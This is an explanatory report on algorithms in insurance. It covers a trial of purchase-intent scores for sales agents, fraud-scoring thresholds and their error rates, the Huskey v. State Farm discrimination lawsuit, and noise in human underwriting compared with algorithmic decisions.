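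Liu writes that agents with the score brought in riskier customers. Average claims were nearly the same in the two groups (0.275 on the log scale with the score and 0.257 without), so any extra risk came mainly from who bought the larger policies. Liu acknowledges that people with more cover may claim more because they have it, for example by taking less care or reporting smaller losses. Random assignment makes this less likely to explain a difference between the groups, unless the score also changed how agents looked after customers after the sale.

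Liu found that neither the tags nor the percentages predicted later claims. High-intent customers had slightly lower claims than low-intent ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error. People who expect to fall ill have a good reason to read about insurance, but people also read about it for many other reasons, such as a relative's illness or a disaster in the news. If adverse selection did worsen, the cause was more likely something the agents did than the algorithm's choice of customers.

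Agents could have limited the cost by steering riskier customers to more expensive products. They don't set prices, but an independent agent can choose among the products of many insurers. In both groups, customers who went on to claim more had paid slightly higher premiums, and the score had no detectable effect on this relationship. Liu concludes that agents with the score brought in extra risk without higher premiums to match.

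### Whether saved time went into judging risk

Telling agents which customers would buy could plausibly lead them to collect either more or less information about risk. Slides that Liu presented in May 2024 divide an agent's time among judging who will buy, judging risk and finding new customers. Software that speeds up the first task frees time for the other two. If the agent uses that time to ask about health, the software has "crowded in" information about risk. If selling now earns her more per hour, she may instead pursue more customers and ask each of them less, which crowds that information out.

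On balance, the claims data suggest crowding out. The app's records should be a better test because they show what agents did, not just how the policies turned out. Liu counted how often agents opened the health declaration pages, which list what an insurer needs to know about an applicant. Among agents without the score, these pages made up 26.3% of the combined views of health declaration pages and visitor pages. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower among agents with the score.

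Liu recognises a problem with this measure. The score appeared on the visitor pages, so agents had a new reason to open them. Opening more of these pages would lower the percentage even if agents read as many health declarations as before.

Liu therefore compares health checks with interest in products. For every 100 product pages they opened, agents without the score opened 4.7 more health declaration pages, while agents with the score opened 1.7 more. Searches for diseases and previews of the underwriting result similarly rose less with product views when agents had the score. Liu takes this as evidence that agents put less effort into checking risk as they sold more.

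But the same model also estimates that agents with the score started from a higher level, with 7.8 more views of health declarations before counting any product pages. The two lines cross at

7.8 ÷ 0.030 = about 260 product pages.

Below that number, agents with the score opened more health declarations than agents without it. The result suggests that health checks rose less with product browsing among agents with the score, but it does not establish that they made fewer checks in total. The app also does not record questions agents asked in person or by telephone, and Liu expects much of the information about risk to come from those conversations.

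Some differences among agents and among customers fit the crowding-out account. The rise in adverse selection was smaller among agents who had previously sold for fewer than seven insurers. Liu argues that these agents had more to lose if one of those insurers dropped them. But agents chose how many insurers to work with, so the smaller rise may instead reflect cautious agents' preference for working with a few. The rise was larger among former clients with a middle tag, who are easy to sell to again. It also appeared larger among former clients with a high tag, but that difference could be due to chance.

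Liu believes that agents rationally put their limited attention where it brought the greatest return. They may instead have followed whatever the screen made prominent. Liu tests this second explanation on visitors who had clicked within the past week, and rejects it because the estimates are not statistically significant. But the estimates are about 1.5 with standard errors of about 1.2, which is far too imprecise to rule it out. The difference matters in practice because changing agents' pay would address the first cause, while changing the screen might be enough for the second.

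Overall, the evidence makes crowding out more likely than crowding in. The rise in sales seems fairly well established, and a rise in adverse selection seems a serious possibility.

### Commission rewarded the sale

The agents did not have to use the score. They could pursue a visitor with a low tag, ignore one with a high tag and turn away anyone they thought too risky. This freedom gave the insurer little protection, because the agents and the insurer had different goals.

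The agency's agents receive their commission when the customer signs. Suppose a customer with an undisclosed heart condition applies for a policy with a premium of 1,000 yuan and has expected claims of 1,500 yuan. At a commission rate of 20%, close to the average in the trial, the agent earns 200 yuan. The insurer loses an average of 700 yuan on such a policy, 500 because the claims exceed the premium and 200 in commission. If the agent asks about the customer's heart and reports the answer, the insurer may refuse the application, and the agent would then earn nothing.

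Careless agents face penalties. An insurer may stop working with them, and the agency, insurers or regulators can blacklist them, temporarily or permanently barring them from selling. In serious cases they can be legally liable for incorrect disclosures. About 6% of the agents in the sample had been blacklisted at some point. But these penalties are uncertain and arrive months or years after the commission, so the 100-day trial may have ended before many agents felt them.

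The score made this old conflict more important by raising the return on selling. It contained nothing about risk, so an agent could sell to exactly the people it identified and still leave the insurer worse off. Override rates would not reveal the problem, and an examiner who checked whether high-intent customers bought would conclude that the software worked and the agents used it well.

The Medicare agents studied by Gruber and colleagues had no such motive, so it is hard to predict from their results how agents on commission would use a similar tool.

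We don't know whether the Chinese insurers gained or lost overall. The extra premiums came to 276 yuan per agent. Agents received 91 yuan of that in commission, which left at most 185 yuan for claims and other costs. Liu does not estimate the extra claims in yuan and draws no conclusion about the overall effect on welfare.

Liu suggests holding back or reclaiming part of the commission when a policy turns out badly. This would give agents a reason to care about claims, but they would also lose some commission to bad luck, and they might avoid customers who are ill but willing to pay a fair price. Liu also recommends that insurers coordinate their marketing and risk models, which separate departments often build. The trial tested neither idea, and Liu leaves open how agents would respond to a score that predicted risk.

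### Later research on insurance agents

The April 2024 version of the study is a working paper, and an undated CV from Tsinghua PBCSF, Liu's business school, also lists it as one. The study covers one tool at one company, and nobody appears to have repeated it elsewhere.

The software in the trial predicted behaviour from data and did not write or converse. Liu compares the trial with a 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a generative AI assistant for customer support workers at a software company. Productivity there also rose by 14% on average, with larger gains for less experienced workers. But those workers answered technical questions from existing customers and did not assess risks.

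Few experiments seem to have tested generative AI with insurance agents. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) describes a large-language-model chatbot that looks up policy information for independent agents. Two users ran four kinds of search with and without it. The average search took 5.13 seconds with the chatbot and 7.55 seconds without it. Most of the time saved was in finding which vehicles a policy covered. Checking whether a customer could use automatic payment took 5.2 seconds with the chatbot and 5.4 seconds without it.

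According to the paper, the 2.42 seconds saved per search should add up for an agency with many customers. The test had only two users, so even the time saving is uncertain. It also measured only how quickly people found facts already on file, so it can't show whether agents would use the saved time to ask better questions about risk or call more customers.

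## Fraud scores, investigators and the lawsuit against State Farm

The scores that insurance agents receive influence what customers buy, while a fraud score influences how an insurer treats a customer who makes a claim. If a high score sends an honest customer's claim to the special investigation unit, an investigator there can prevent a refusal, but the customer still goes through the delay and questioning that the score led to.

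### How insurers build a fraud score

The simplest method is a set of hand-written rules. A rule might flag any theft claim made within 30 days of buying the policy. Rules are easy to explain, but they catch only schemes someone has already thought of, and a fraudster who learns about the 30-day rule can avoid it by filing on day 31.

A supervised model learns from past claims that the insurer has labelled fraudulent or honest. One common type uses many decision trees, each of which sorts claims by a series of questions, such as whether the policy is new and whether the amount exceeds $5,000. The model combines the trees' results into an estimated probability of fraud. Because fraud is rare, the model has few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters also change their methods, so what the model learned last year may be out of date.

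Anomaly detection needs no labels, since it measures how far a claim is from the usual pattern. If water damage to a kitchen costs $6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500, a claim for $12,000 is

(12,000 − 6,000) ÷ 1,500 = 4 standard deviations above the average.

This can reveal a new kind of fraud, but it will also flag an honest customer with an expensive kitchen.

Insurers use network analysis to find links among claimants and the businesses that treat them or repair their property. One whiplash claim may look ordinary by itself, but six drivers from unrelated collisions who used the same clinic and gave the same phone number look like a fraud ring. Links can also be innocent, because relatives share addresses and bank accounts, and a small town may have only one garage.

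Insurers often combine these methods. Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which began a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, describes a product from the company FRISS that uses an insurer's own rules, thousands of decision trees, network analysis and a search for suspicious words. The software calculates a new score whenever someone adds details to the claim, and again before payment. The plaintiff took this description largely from marketing material, so it covers what FRISS sells rather than how any particular insurer uses it.

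### How a threshold sends a claim to an investigator

According to the complaint, an adjuster can quickly review a claim with a FRISS score of 50 or less, or the insurer can fast-track payment. A score slightly above 50 is a sign that the adjuster should take more time and perhaps ask a supervisor before paying. Claims with high scores go to specialists.

An insurer could choose its threshold by comparing costs. Suppose an investigation costs $500, exposes any fraud and saves $8,000 when it does. If p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, investigating is worthwhile for the insurer when

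p × 8,000 > 500, or p > 6.25%.

Now suppose an investigation also costs an honest claimant $300 in lost time and delayed repairs. Counting this cost, it is worthwhile only when

p × 8,000 > 500 + (1 − p) × 300, or p > about 9.6%.

The insurer doesn't pay the $300, so it has a financial reason to investigate too many people. In practice, the size of the investigation team may matter more than either calculation. A team that can handle 3,000 cases a year may receive the 3,000 highest-scoring claims.

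### What investigators can correct

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the frauds and 5% of the honest claims:

frauds flagged = 2,000 × 0.80 = 1,600
honest claims flagged = 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900
total flags = 6,500

About 25% of the flagged claims are fraudulent (1,600 of 6,500). This is useful to investigators, who would find fraud in only 2% of claims if they picked them at random. But about three out of four flagged claimants are honest, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to one and even a small error rate affects many of them. If only 0.5% of claims were fraudulent, about 7% of the same software's flags would be correct. An insurer can't be sure of its own fraud rate because it doesn't know how much fraud it has missed.

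Now suppose investigators clear 90% of the honest people they examine, releasing 4,410 and wrongly refusing 490. If they also recognise every fraud that reaches them, they refuse 2,090 claims in total. About 23% of those refusals are mistakes, even though an experienced investigator's finding of fraud sounds much more reliable than a computer's flag.

The investigators still prevent many wrongful refusals. If the insurer had automatically refused every flagged claim, it would have turned away 4,900 honest people instead of 490. This benefit depends on the investigators' willingness to disagree with the software. If automation bias led them to clear only 70% of the honest claimants, they would wrongly refuse 1,470.

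Investigators cannot fix two other problems. All 4,900 honest claimants wait longer, including the 4,410 whom the investigators clear. Nobody examines the 400 frauds that the software missed unless an adjuster happens to notice one.

Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. The middle column of this table repeats the example, and the other two show what might happen if the same software used different thresholds.

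| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 11,760 | 4,900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 13% | 25% | 55% |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Raising the threshold from the middle setting to the high one would spare 3,920 honest people an investigation but miss another 400 frauds.

### How past investigations affect new scores

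Training a supervised model requires knowing which past claims were fraudulent, but the insurer knows only what its investigators concluded about the claims they examined. Their earlier choices about whom to investigate therefore affect the model's scores for new claims.

Suppose two towns each produce 10,000 claims, including 200 frauds. For years, investigators have checked 10% of claims in the first town and 5% in the second. They pick claims at random and recognise every fraud they see, so they find 20 frauds in the first town and 10 in the second. If the insurer labels all the remaining claims honest, its data will show a fraud rate of 0.2% in the first town and 0.1% in the second. A model trained on these data will rate people in the first town as twice as risky. The insurer will then investigate more claims there and find more fraud, which will seem to confirm the model's ratings.

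One remedy is to train the model only on investigated claims. This would work here because investigators found fraud in 2% of the claims they checked in each town (20 of 1,000 and 10 of 500). But investigators rarely choose claims at random. If they checked any slightly odd claim in the first town and only blatant cases in the second, fraud would look more common in the second. The bias can go in either direction, and the insurer may be unable to tell which.

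Investigators' mistakes also enter the data used to train the next model. In the example with 100,000 claims, the 490 honest people whom investigators refused would count as fraudsters, and the 400 missed frauds would count as honest claims. If investigators had been harsher towards one group of customers, the model would overestimate how much fraud that group commits.

The Center for Economic Justice raised this concern in a May 2021 letter to the NAIC. The *Class Action Complaint* quotes the letter: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." The Center named FRISS among companies whose systems used data "known to be biased against communities of color". This is an advocate's criticism, and the passages in the complaint don't include a test of FRISS's scores.

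Insurers can reduce the problem by investigating a random sample of claims with low scores. Without some check of this kind, an insurer can't estimate how much fraud the software misses or whether it misses more in some groups than in others. The check would catch little fraud itself. In the example, 400 of the 93,500 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so investigating 1,000 of them at random would uncover about four frauds and bother about 996 honest people.

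### What Dutch insurers show their staff

Insurers say little publicly about how their adjusters and investigators use fraud scores. For *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims*, Van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues (2023) interviewed five people in the Dutch industry for about an hour each: a manager at a centre against financial crime, a chief analytics officer, a head of anti-fraud, an ethicist and an actuary.

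The interviewees came from four organisations, and the analytics officer and the head of anti-fraud worked for the same one. The manager speaks of "our members", so the manager's organisation appears to be a trade association rather than an insurer. The Dutch Association of Insurers was a partner in the research. The study therefore gives a useful account of what a few senior people say their companies do, but it can't show how adjusters and investigators behave when a suspicious claim reaches them.

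A Dutch insurer first checks a claim against shared databases, which can reveal that the customer has claimed for the same loss elsewhere or has a record of fraud. At some insurers, software then either approves the claim or sends it to an adjuster. An adjuster who remains suspicious passes the claim to an investigator, who must collect legal evidence and decides independently. If the investigator finds fraud, the insurer refuses the claim and can report the fraud to a warning register. Other insurers can consult this register, so a mistaken finding could also harm an honest customer when she applies to another insurer.

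The companies mainly use machine learning to sort claims by suspicion, often alongside rules. They have avoided complex neural networks, partly because managers and staff want to understand the results. The head of anti-fraud believes only a person can detect fraud, and so calls the software a "fraud risk model".

At the organisation where the head of anti-fraud and the analytics officer work, the adjuster sees a high, medium or low score with a short explanation, such as that the price is unusual or that another policyholder used the same bank account in a similar claim. The adjuster can see from the explanation where to look first.

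The ethicist's organisation gives investigators less information. It uses scores to decide which cases come first, but investigators begin with what the ethicist calls "a clean slate", without the score or the factors behind it. This is meant to keep the software's output from influencing their judgment, but it can only partly succeed because, as the ethicist admits, they know that the file was sent to them as a possible fraud.

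Van den Berg and colleagues did not test which approach leads to better decisions. An explanation could save time, or it could lead an investigator to look only for confirmation. The analytics officer worries about staff who trust the model too much, and about veterans who ask why, after 20 years in the job, they should trust it at all. Without figures for correct and incorrect overrides, it's impossible to say which is the bigger problem.

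Explanations are also limited because they show why the software flagged a claim, which is of little help in deciding whether it was right. Some of the companies use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the facts that raised or lowered it. On a claim with a high score, SHAP might attribute much of the score to a new policy and a large invoice. But van den Berg and colleagues cite research finding that such methods give very similar explanations for fraudulent claims and false positives, because the model has classified both as suspicious. In the earlier example, the investigator would see much the same reasons for the 1,600 fraudsters as for the 4,900 honest claimants.

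The interviews also show how discrimination can enter a model by accident. One company had excluded customers' country of origin from its data but kept their marital status. One of the possible answers was "married outside of the Netherlands", which could reveal a foreign background. A bias-detection tool found the problem, and the company reduced the answers to yes and no. An investigator reading one file at a time would have been unlikely to notice it.

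### Why insurers withhold reasons from claimants

Under the Dutch association's ethical framework, which binds its members, customers can obtain an explanation of an AI system's results and ask for a person to intervene. Insurers are reluctant to give every detail in fraud cases because they fear that a full list of warning signs would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. A suspect who knows what investigators are looking for may also change her story or destroy evidence. Some companies also want to protect models they spent money developing.

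The manager at the centre against financial crime told van den Berg and colleagues that an insurer must tell customers when it processes their personal data and explain why a decision is taking longer, but doesn't have to describe everything it is doing. The ethicist would give customers whatever level of explanation they asked for. The actuary said that an adjuster who doesn't understand why the software requests a document can't explain the request to the customer.

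Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. If the software flags a woman because her bank account appears in her brother's earlier claim, she could explain the connection in one sentence, but only if someone asks about it. Insurers can justify staying silent during an investigation because disclosure might spoil it. That reason is weaker once the investigation ends, particularly if the insurer has refused to pay. Disclosure could still help fraudsters after that, but this concern applies more to the exact rules and thresholds than to a fact about the customer's own claim.

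The companies say they accept missing some fraud so that they can treat customers fairly. The head of anti-fraud said it was better to miss some fraud than to use less ethical or transparent methods. Van den Berg and colleagues don't report the companies' thresholds or false positive rates, which would show how far the companies act on this.

### The survey behind Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued State Farm Fire & Casualty Company in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, alleging that automated screening of this kind harms Black homeowners. She wants to represent Black customers in six Midwestern states whose claims involved extra paperwork, at least three contacts with staff or a wait of more than a month. A second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case in March 2023.

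Huskey alleges that hail damaged her roof in June 2021 and that State Farm took more than a month to respond. An adjuster then declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after her claim, State Farm agreed to pay for interior repairs only. She says leaks meanwhile damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms, and estimates she had 20 to 30 conversations with the company.

Wynn alleges that a storm blew the roof membrane off her townhouse and that her claim took three months longer than that of a white neighbour who was also insured by State Farm, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*. She also says that she had to provide more paperwork and received less coverage, according to the court's 2023 opinion in *Huskey v. State Farm*.

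As summarised in the court papers, neither story includes a score on the homeowner's claim. The main evidence of a wider pattern is a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders. The *Class Action Complaint* gives the following results. The margins in the last column are rough 95% ranges that assume everyone answered each question and the respondents were a simple random sample.

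| Reported experience | White | Black | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% | −9 (±8) |
| State Farm asked for more documents | 46% | 64% | +18 (±9) |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | +9 (±9) |

The difference in requests for documents is the strongest result. According to the complaint, chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the difference in payment times. The figure for the difference in contacts with staff is less than 10%, which the complaint calls statistically significant, although researchers usually require less than 5%. The categories for contacts also overlap, since "one-to-three" and "three or more" both include three contacts.

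Slow claims were common for white respondents too. By the same figures, 61% of them did not receive payment within a month. The survey therefore supports the claim that Black customers had more trouble on average, but it does not show that a long wait in a particular case is evidence of discrimination.

### The alleged route from an algorithm to extra scrutiny

The complaint alleges that State Farm uses software to separate simple claims, which it can pay almost immediately, from claims that need more attention. It says the software relies on information that can stand in for race, such as voice, location and browsing history, and on past claims data that already contain racial bias. It also alleges that the software then gives Black customers higher risk scores, and that adjusters receive extra tasks to complete before payment.

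Much of this is inference, and the complaint makes its central allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know directly. It notes that in the 2019 fiscal year State Farm was the largest customer of Duck Creek Technologies, which sells claims management software. Duck Creek has worked with FRISS since at least 2018. From this the complaint infers that State Farm used Duck Creek's claims product, the FRISS score "and/or other similar internal and external tools". A business relationship with Duck Creek does not establish that State Farm used FRISS to score home insurance claims.

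The complaint also cites State Farm's website, where the company lists the kinds of personal data it collects and says it uses them for purposes including processing claims and preventing fraud. This makes the allegation more plausible, but it doesn't show which data go into a fraud score. The complaint quotes FRISS marketing that promotes neighbourhood data such as "the degree of urbanization". The Dutch manager, by contrast, told van den Berg and colleagues that using area codes to detect fraud was "a no go".

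The plaintiffs argue that State Farm could have looked for racial differences in its own records and adopted a less discriminatory method. They cite a State Farm patent that describes training a model that sets premiums to ignore factors that lead to unwanted discrimination. The patent suggests that the company knew about the general problem, but it is not evidence that the company's claims software had the problem.

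### What the survey cannot show about the algorithm

The respondents could not see whether software had scored their claims, and their answers combine the effects of the software, the damage, the adjuster and anyone else involved. The complaint reports no adjustment for the kind of damage, the size of the claim or the age of the house, each of which could affect how long a claim takes. People may also misremember how many times they spoke to an insurer.

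Even if State Farm's own conduct caused the whole difference, no one could tell from the survey whether the software or the company's employees were responsible. Two hypothetical explanations fit the figures for extra documents equally well.

In the first, adjusters treat everyone alike. They ask for more documents in 80% of flagged claims and 30% of other claims. The software, however, flags 32% of white customers and 68% of Black customers. The share of customers who must send more documents is

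white: 0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 30% = 46%
Black: 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 30% = 64%.

In the second, the software flags 32% of both groups, but adjusters are harder on Black customers. They ask for more documents from 98% of the Black customers whose claims it flags and 48% of the others, and they treat white customers as before:

Black: 0.32 × 98% + 0.68 × 48% = 64%.

In the first case State Farm would need to change the software, and in the second it would need to change how adjusters behave. The two causes together could also produce the same result. Telling these possibilities apart would require a record of each score before the adjuster acted, the adjuster's later requests and the customer's race.

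Huskey's complaint is largely about delay, paperwork and repeated calls, which come before the final decision and affect a customer even if an adjuster eventually approves her claim in full. If the software assigns the paperwork and calls automatically, as the complaint alleges, an adjuster with complete authority over the payment may have little control over the work and delay the customer faces.

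### State Farm's defence and the 2023 ruling

State Farm denies the allegations. A spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the company treats all customers with fairness and respect and is dedicated to promptly paying what it owes.

In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) argued that the plaintiffs had pointed to an "unspecified combination" of tools that "somehow" affected Black customers. It also argued that the lawsuit was blocked by the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which limits how far some federal laws can interfere with state insurance law. The lack of detail about the tools is a real weakness in the plaintiffs' case, although customers can hardly be expected to know the details of software that their insurer keeps confidential.

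The plaintiffs argue that State Farm's practices have a disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral policy harms one racial group more than another. They do not accuse the company of intending to discriminate. According to *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability*, a summary by the law firm Clausen Miller, a claim based on statistics must identify a disparity and a specific policy that caused it.

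On September 11, 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall allowed part of the case to continue. The surviving claim relies on a section of the Fair Housing Act that prohibits discrimination in services connected with housing. She found that the plaintiffs had "plausibly" alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

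The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' other two claims under the Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a university-run record of the case. One claim failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that State Farm's actions made their homes unavailable, and the other because the section it relied on did not cover insurers. The judge also dismissed Huskey's request for a court order to change State Farm's practices, because Huskey was no longer a customer. The judge rejected the McCarran-Ferguson argument but said the answer could change as the case developed.

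At this stage, a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would make discrimination plausible. Kendall did not decide whether State Farm used biased software or treated Black customers worse.

### The search for the software

The two sides then disagreed about what State Farm had to disclose. The plaintiffs wanted a broad search, while State Farm wanted to limit it to machine learning and AI. In February 2024, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani ordered a compromise in which the first phase would cover any algorithmic tool that State Farm used to separate possibly fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, whether or not it involved AI.

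This was a sensible choice because simple rules can cause the same delays as machine learning. But the judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know "if any of these tools actually exist", that the court did not know either, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left for a second phase the data on the whole group of customers, which could test the survey's findings.

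In 2024 the plaintiffs also demanded records from seven other companies, including Duck Creek. The court put those demands on hold while it considered State Farm's request for protection from them. On January 14, 2025, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert granted State Farm's request and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more disclosure, according to the *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. He ruled "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could ask again, and gave State Farm guidance on adding to its earlier answers.

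Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm’s AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*, published in November 2025, describes the case as mature and close to a trial. This seems too optimistic. The court had planned a second phase of discovery, and it would still have to decide whether the plaintiffs could represent other customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says discovery was continuing on February 19, 2026, and lists no winner or relief.

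Bailey writes in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case "in March", apparently March 2026. The Clearinghouse's records can't confirm or rule this out, because its summary ends in February 2026 and its list of docket entries ends in May 2024. State Farm had already lost its main attempt at dismissal in September 2023 and filed its answer to the complaint that October, so Bailey may be describing a new motion or may have misdated the earlier ruling. A refusal to dismiss would let the case continue without settling whether an algorithm caused the differences in the survey.

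## How underwriters differ and how they compare with algorithms

The plaintiffs in the State Farm lawsuit allege that the insurer treated one group of customers worse than another. An insurer can also treat identical customers differently because their files reached different employees. Noise is unwanted variation in the judgments that equally qualified people make on the same case. Bias is an average error in one direction. If every underwriter charges 10% too much, the insurer has a bias. If half charge 10% too much and half 10% too little, it has noise but no bias.

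### An audit of one insurer

The best-known figures on noise in insurance come from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Kahneman told Freakonomics that staff at the insurer being audited wrote the cases and ran the experiment with outside help. He said several dozen underwriters received the same files and each set a premium, and claims adjusters did a similar exercise with claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* dates the study to 2015 and puts the number of underwriters at 48.

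The researchers compared the underwriters in pairs, dividing the gap between two premiums by their average. For quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, the average is $13,100 and the measure is

(16,700 − 9,500) ÷ 13,100 = 55%.

A customer who happens to get the second underwriter would pay 76% more than one who gets the first. The difference between the two quotes is 55% of their average, which is exactly the typical gap, although Insurance Thought Leadership presents them as a more extreme example.

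The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). At the adjusters' median, two people whose valuations average $20,000 would be $8,600 apart. The insurer's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, as did 828 executives from various industries who answered a similar question.

Executives may underestimate noise because they rarely see two employees judge the same file. *Noise*, an article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues that predates the book of the same title, describes a customer of a financial services firm who sent one application to two offices by mistake. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

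Kahneman and his co-authors have not named the insurer or published the case files and individual premiums, so it is hard to know how widely the 55% applies. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Kahneman described underwriters who were pricing cover for financial firms against fraud, according to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). That is a specialised product, and underwriters would probably disagree less over car insurance, where standard rates determine most of the price. In the same interview, Kahneman gave a figure of about 58% for the claims staff, which doesn't match the 43% in the book.

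The audit measured how much underwriters disagreed. It couldn't measure their accuracy, because nobody knows the right premium for an invented customer. In their normal work, underwriters can also question the broker or show a difficult file to a colleague, which might bring their quotes closer together. But when two underwriters quote $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk, at least one of them is wrong.

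### Why the errors do not cancel out

It is tempting to think that high and low quotes balance over thousands of customers. Suppose the right premium for a risk is $13,100, and a rival insurer always quotes exactly that. Of 100 such customers, 50 get a quote of $9,500 from the noisy insurer and 50 get a quote of $16,700. The average quote is correct, but the first 50 customers buy and the other 50 go to the rival. The insurer sells only underpriced policies and falls short by

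50 × $3,600 = $180,000.

Kahneman made a similar point to Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, adding that the insurer had probably survived because its competitors were noisy too.

Estimates of what noise cost this insurer vary widely. A senior executive quoted in the book put the annual cost in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. Kahneman told Freakonomics that noise probably cost the company over a billion dollars a year, and his interviewer, Steve Levitt, remembered the insurer valuing the work at about $2 billion. Levitt had been Kahneman's partner in a consulting firm, so he was not an outside observer. Without the calculations, it seems safest to conclude only that the company thought the cost was large.

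The remedy depends on the kind of noise. If one underwriter's quotes are 15% above her colleagues' on every file, her manager can tell her to lower them. But according to Econlib, the book attributes most noise to how particular people react to particular cases. One underwriter may worry about restaurants and another about old wiring, even though their average prices are the same. Telling them to charge more or less on every file would not correct this.

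Another remedy is to average several independent judgments. Kahneman told Cowen that he would expect 12 underwriters assessing the same risk to eliminate the noise. This is too optimistic. Noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so the typical difference between two teams of 12 would be roughly

55% ÷ √12 = 16%,

which is still more than the executives thought they had to begin with. Reaching 10% would take about 30 underwriters for each policy. An algorithm is a much cheaper way to get consistent prices.

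### Consistent prices can still be wrong

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that algorithms eliminate noise because they give the same answer every time, as long as nobody changes them. He accepts that they may introduce systematic bias. The two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

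The underwriters who quote $9,500 or $16,700 equally often when the right price is $13,100 have zero bias and $3,600 of noise, so their average squared error is about 13 million. An algorithm that always quotes $11,000 has a bias of $2,100 and a squared error of about 4.4 million, so it is more accurate than the underwriters even though its quote is always too low. An algorithm that always quotes $9,000 has a squared error of about 16.8 million and is less accurate than the underwriters.

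The algorithm's consistency also depends on the information it receives. If one underwriter describes a building as a warehouse and another calls it a workshop, the software may return different prices. The noise then comes from how underwriters describe the building rather than how they price it.

An insurer therefore needs to compare the results of both methods on real customers. The audit could not do this, but a study of car loans did.

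### A randomised comparison in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020; final version in *Management Science*, 2025) uses an experiment that randomly assigned each of 140,000 car loan applications to a person or an algorithm. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people. If the 6.8% is a relative reduction, the algorithm would have had about 93 defaults for every 100 among the same number of loans underwritten by people.

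Random assignment makes this strong evidence. The gain in profit came partly from the higher interest rates on the algorithm's loans. A higher profit per loan also doesn't guarantee a higher total profit for the lender. For example, if people make 100 loans at a profit of $1,000 each and an algorithm makes 90 at $1,102, the algorithm's loans earn less in total ($99,180 instead of $100,000).

In this experiment, human underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results declined while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the common practice of giving easy cases to software and difficult ones to people.

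The gap was also wider near underwriting thresholds where an employee's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Suppose a lender offers better terms to anyone who scores at least 600, and an underwriter wants to complete as many loans as possible. She has a reason to read a borderline applicant's income generously. Discussing the study in the conference slides *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) writes that human underwriters did worse where they had most to gain from strategic manipulation. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with human underwriters having conflicting incentives and a limited ability to analyse complex problems.

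The experiment compared human underwriting with "full automation", as Jansen and colleagues put it in slides for a 2021 conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. This is an important limitation for decision support, because the experiment can't show how well an underwriter would do with the algorithm's recommendation in front of her. She might correct the algorithm's worst mistakes or reintroduce the errors that made human lending less profitable.

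### From car loans to insurance

In car insurance, as in car lending, a company prices many similar customers using standard data, competitors can take the good ones, and employees or intermediaries may benefit from closing a sale that later loses money. Underwriters of ordinary car or home policies therefore probably have at least some of the weaknesses that appeared in the lending experiment.

The results carry over less well to commercial insurance, which covers businesses. A lender can lose little more than the amount it lent, but a liability insurer that collects a $50,000 premium may have to pay $5 million. Liability claims may also take years to appear and settle, so it takes longer to find out whether a model's prices were right. And an insurer may have data on millions of drivers but on only a few manufacturers of a particular chemical.

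The same problem arises in lending. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of whether algorithms can replicate human credit ratings, notes that defaults on commercial loans are extremely rare and that lenders usually renegotiate the agreements individually. Testing an algorithm against actual defaults would therefore require a very different analysis from the study's. But the study also gives reasons to think that algorithms might be able to replicate human judgment, even in complex financial work.

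### The case for and against discretion

Larzelere (2021), in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, describes how insurers limit their underwriters' freedom. Written guidelines apply to a whole department, and each underwriter also receives a letter setting out her personal authority, which usually depends on her experience. The guidelines might let her reduce a premium by up to 10%, but only if she judges that the risk justifies it.

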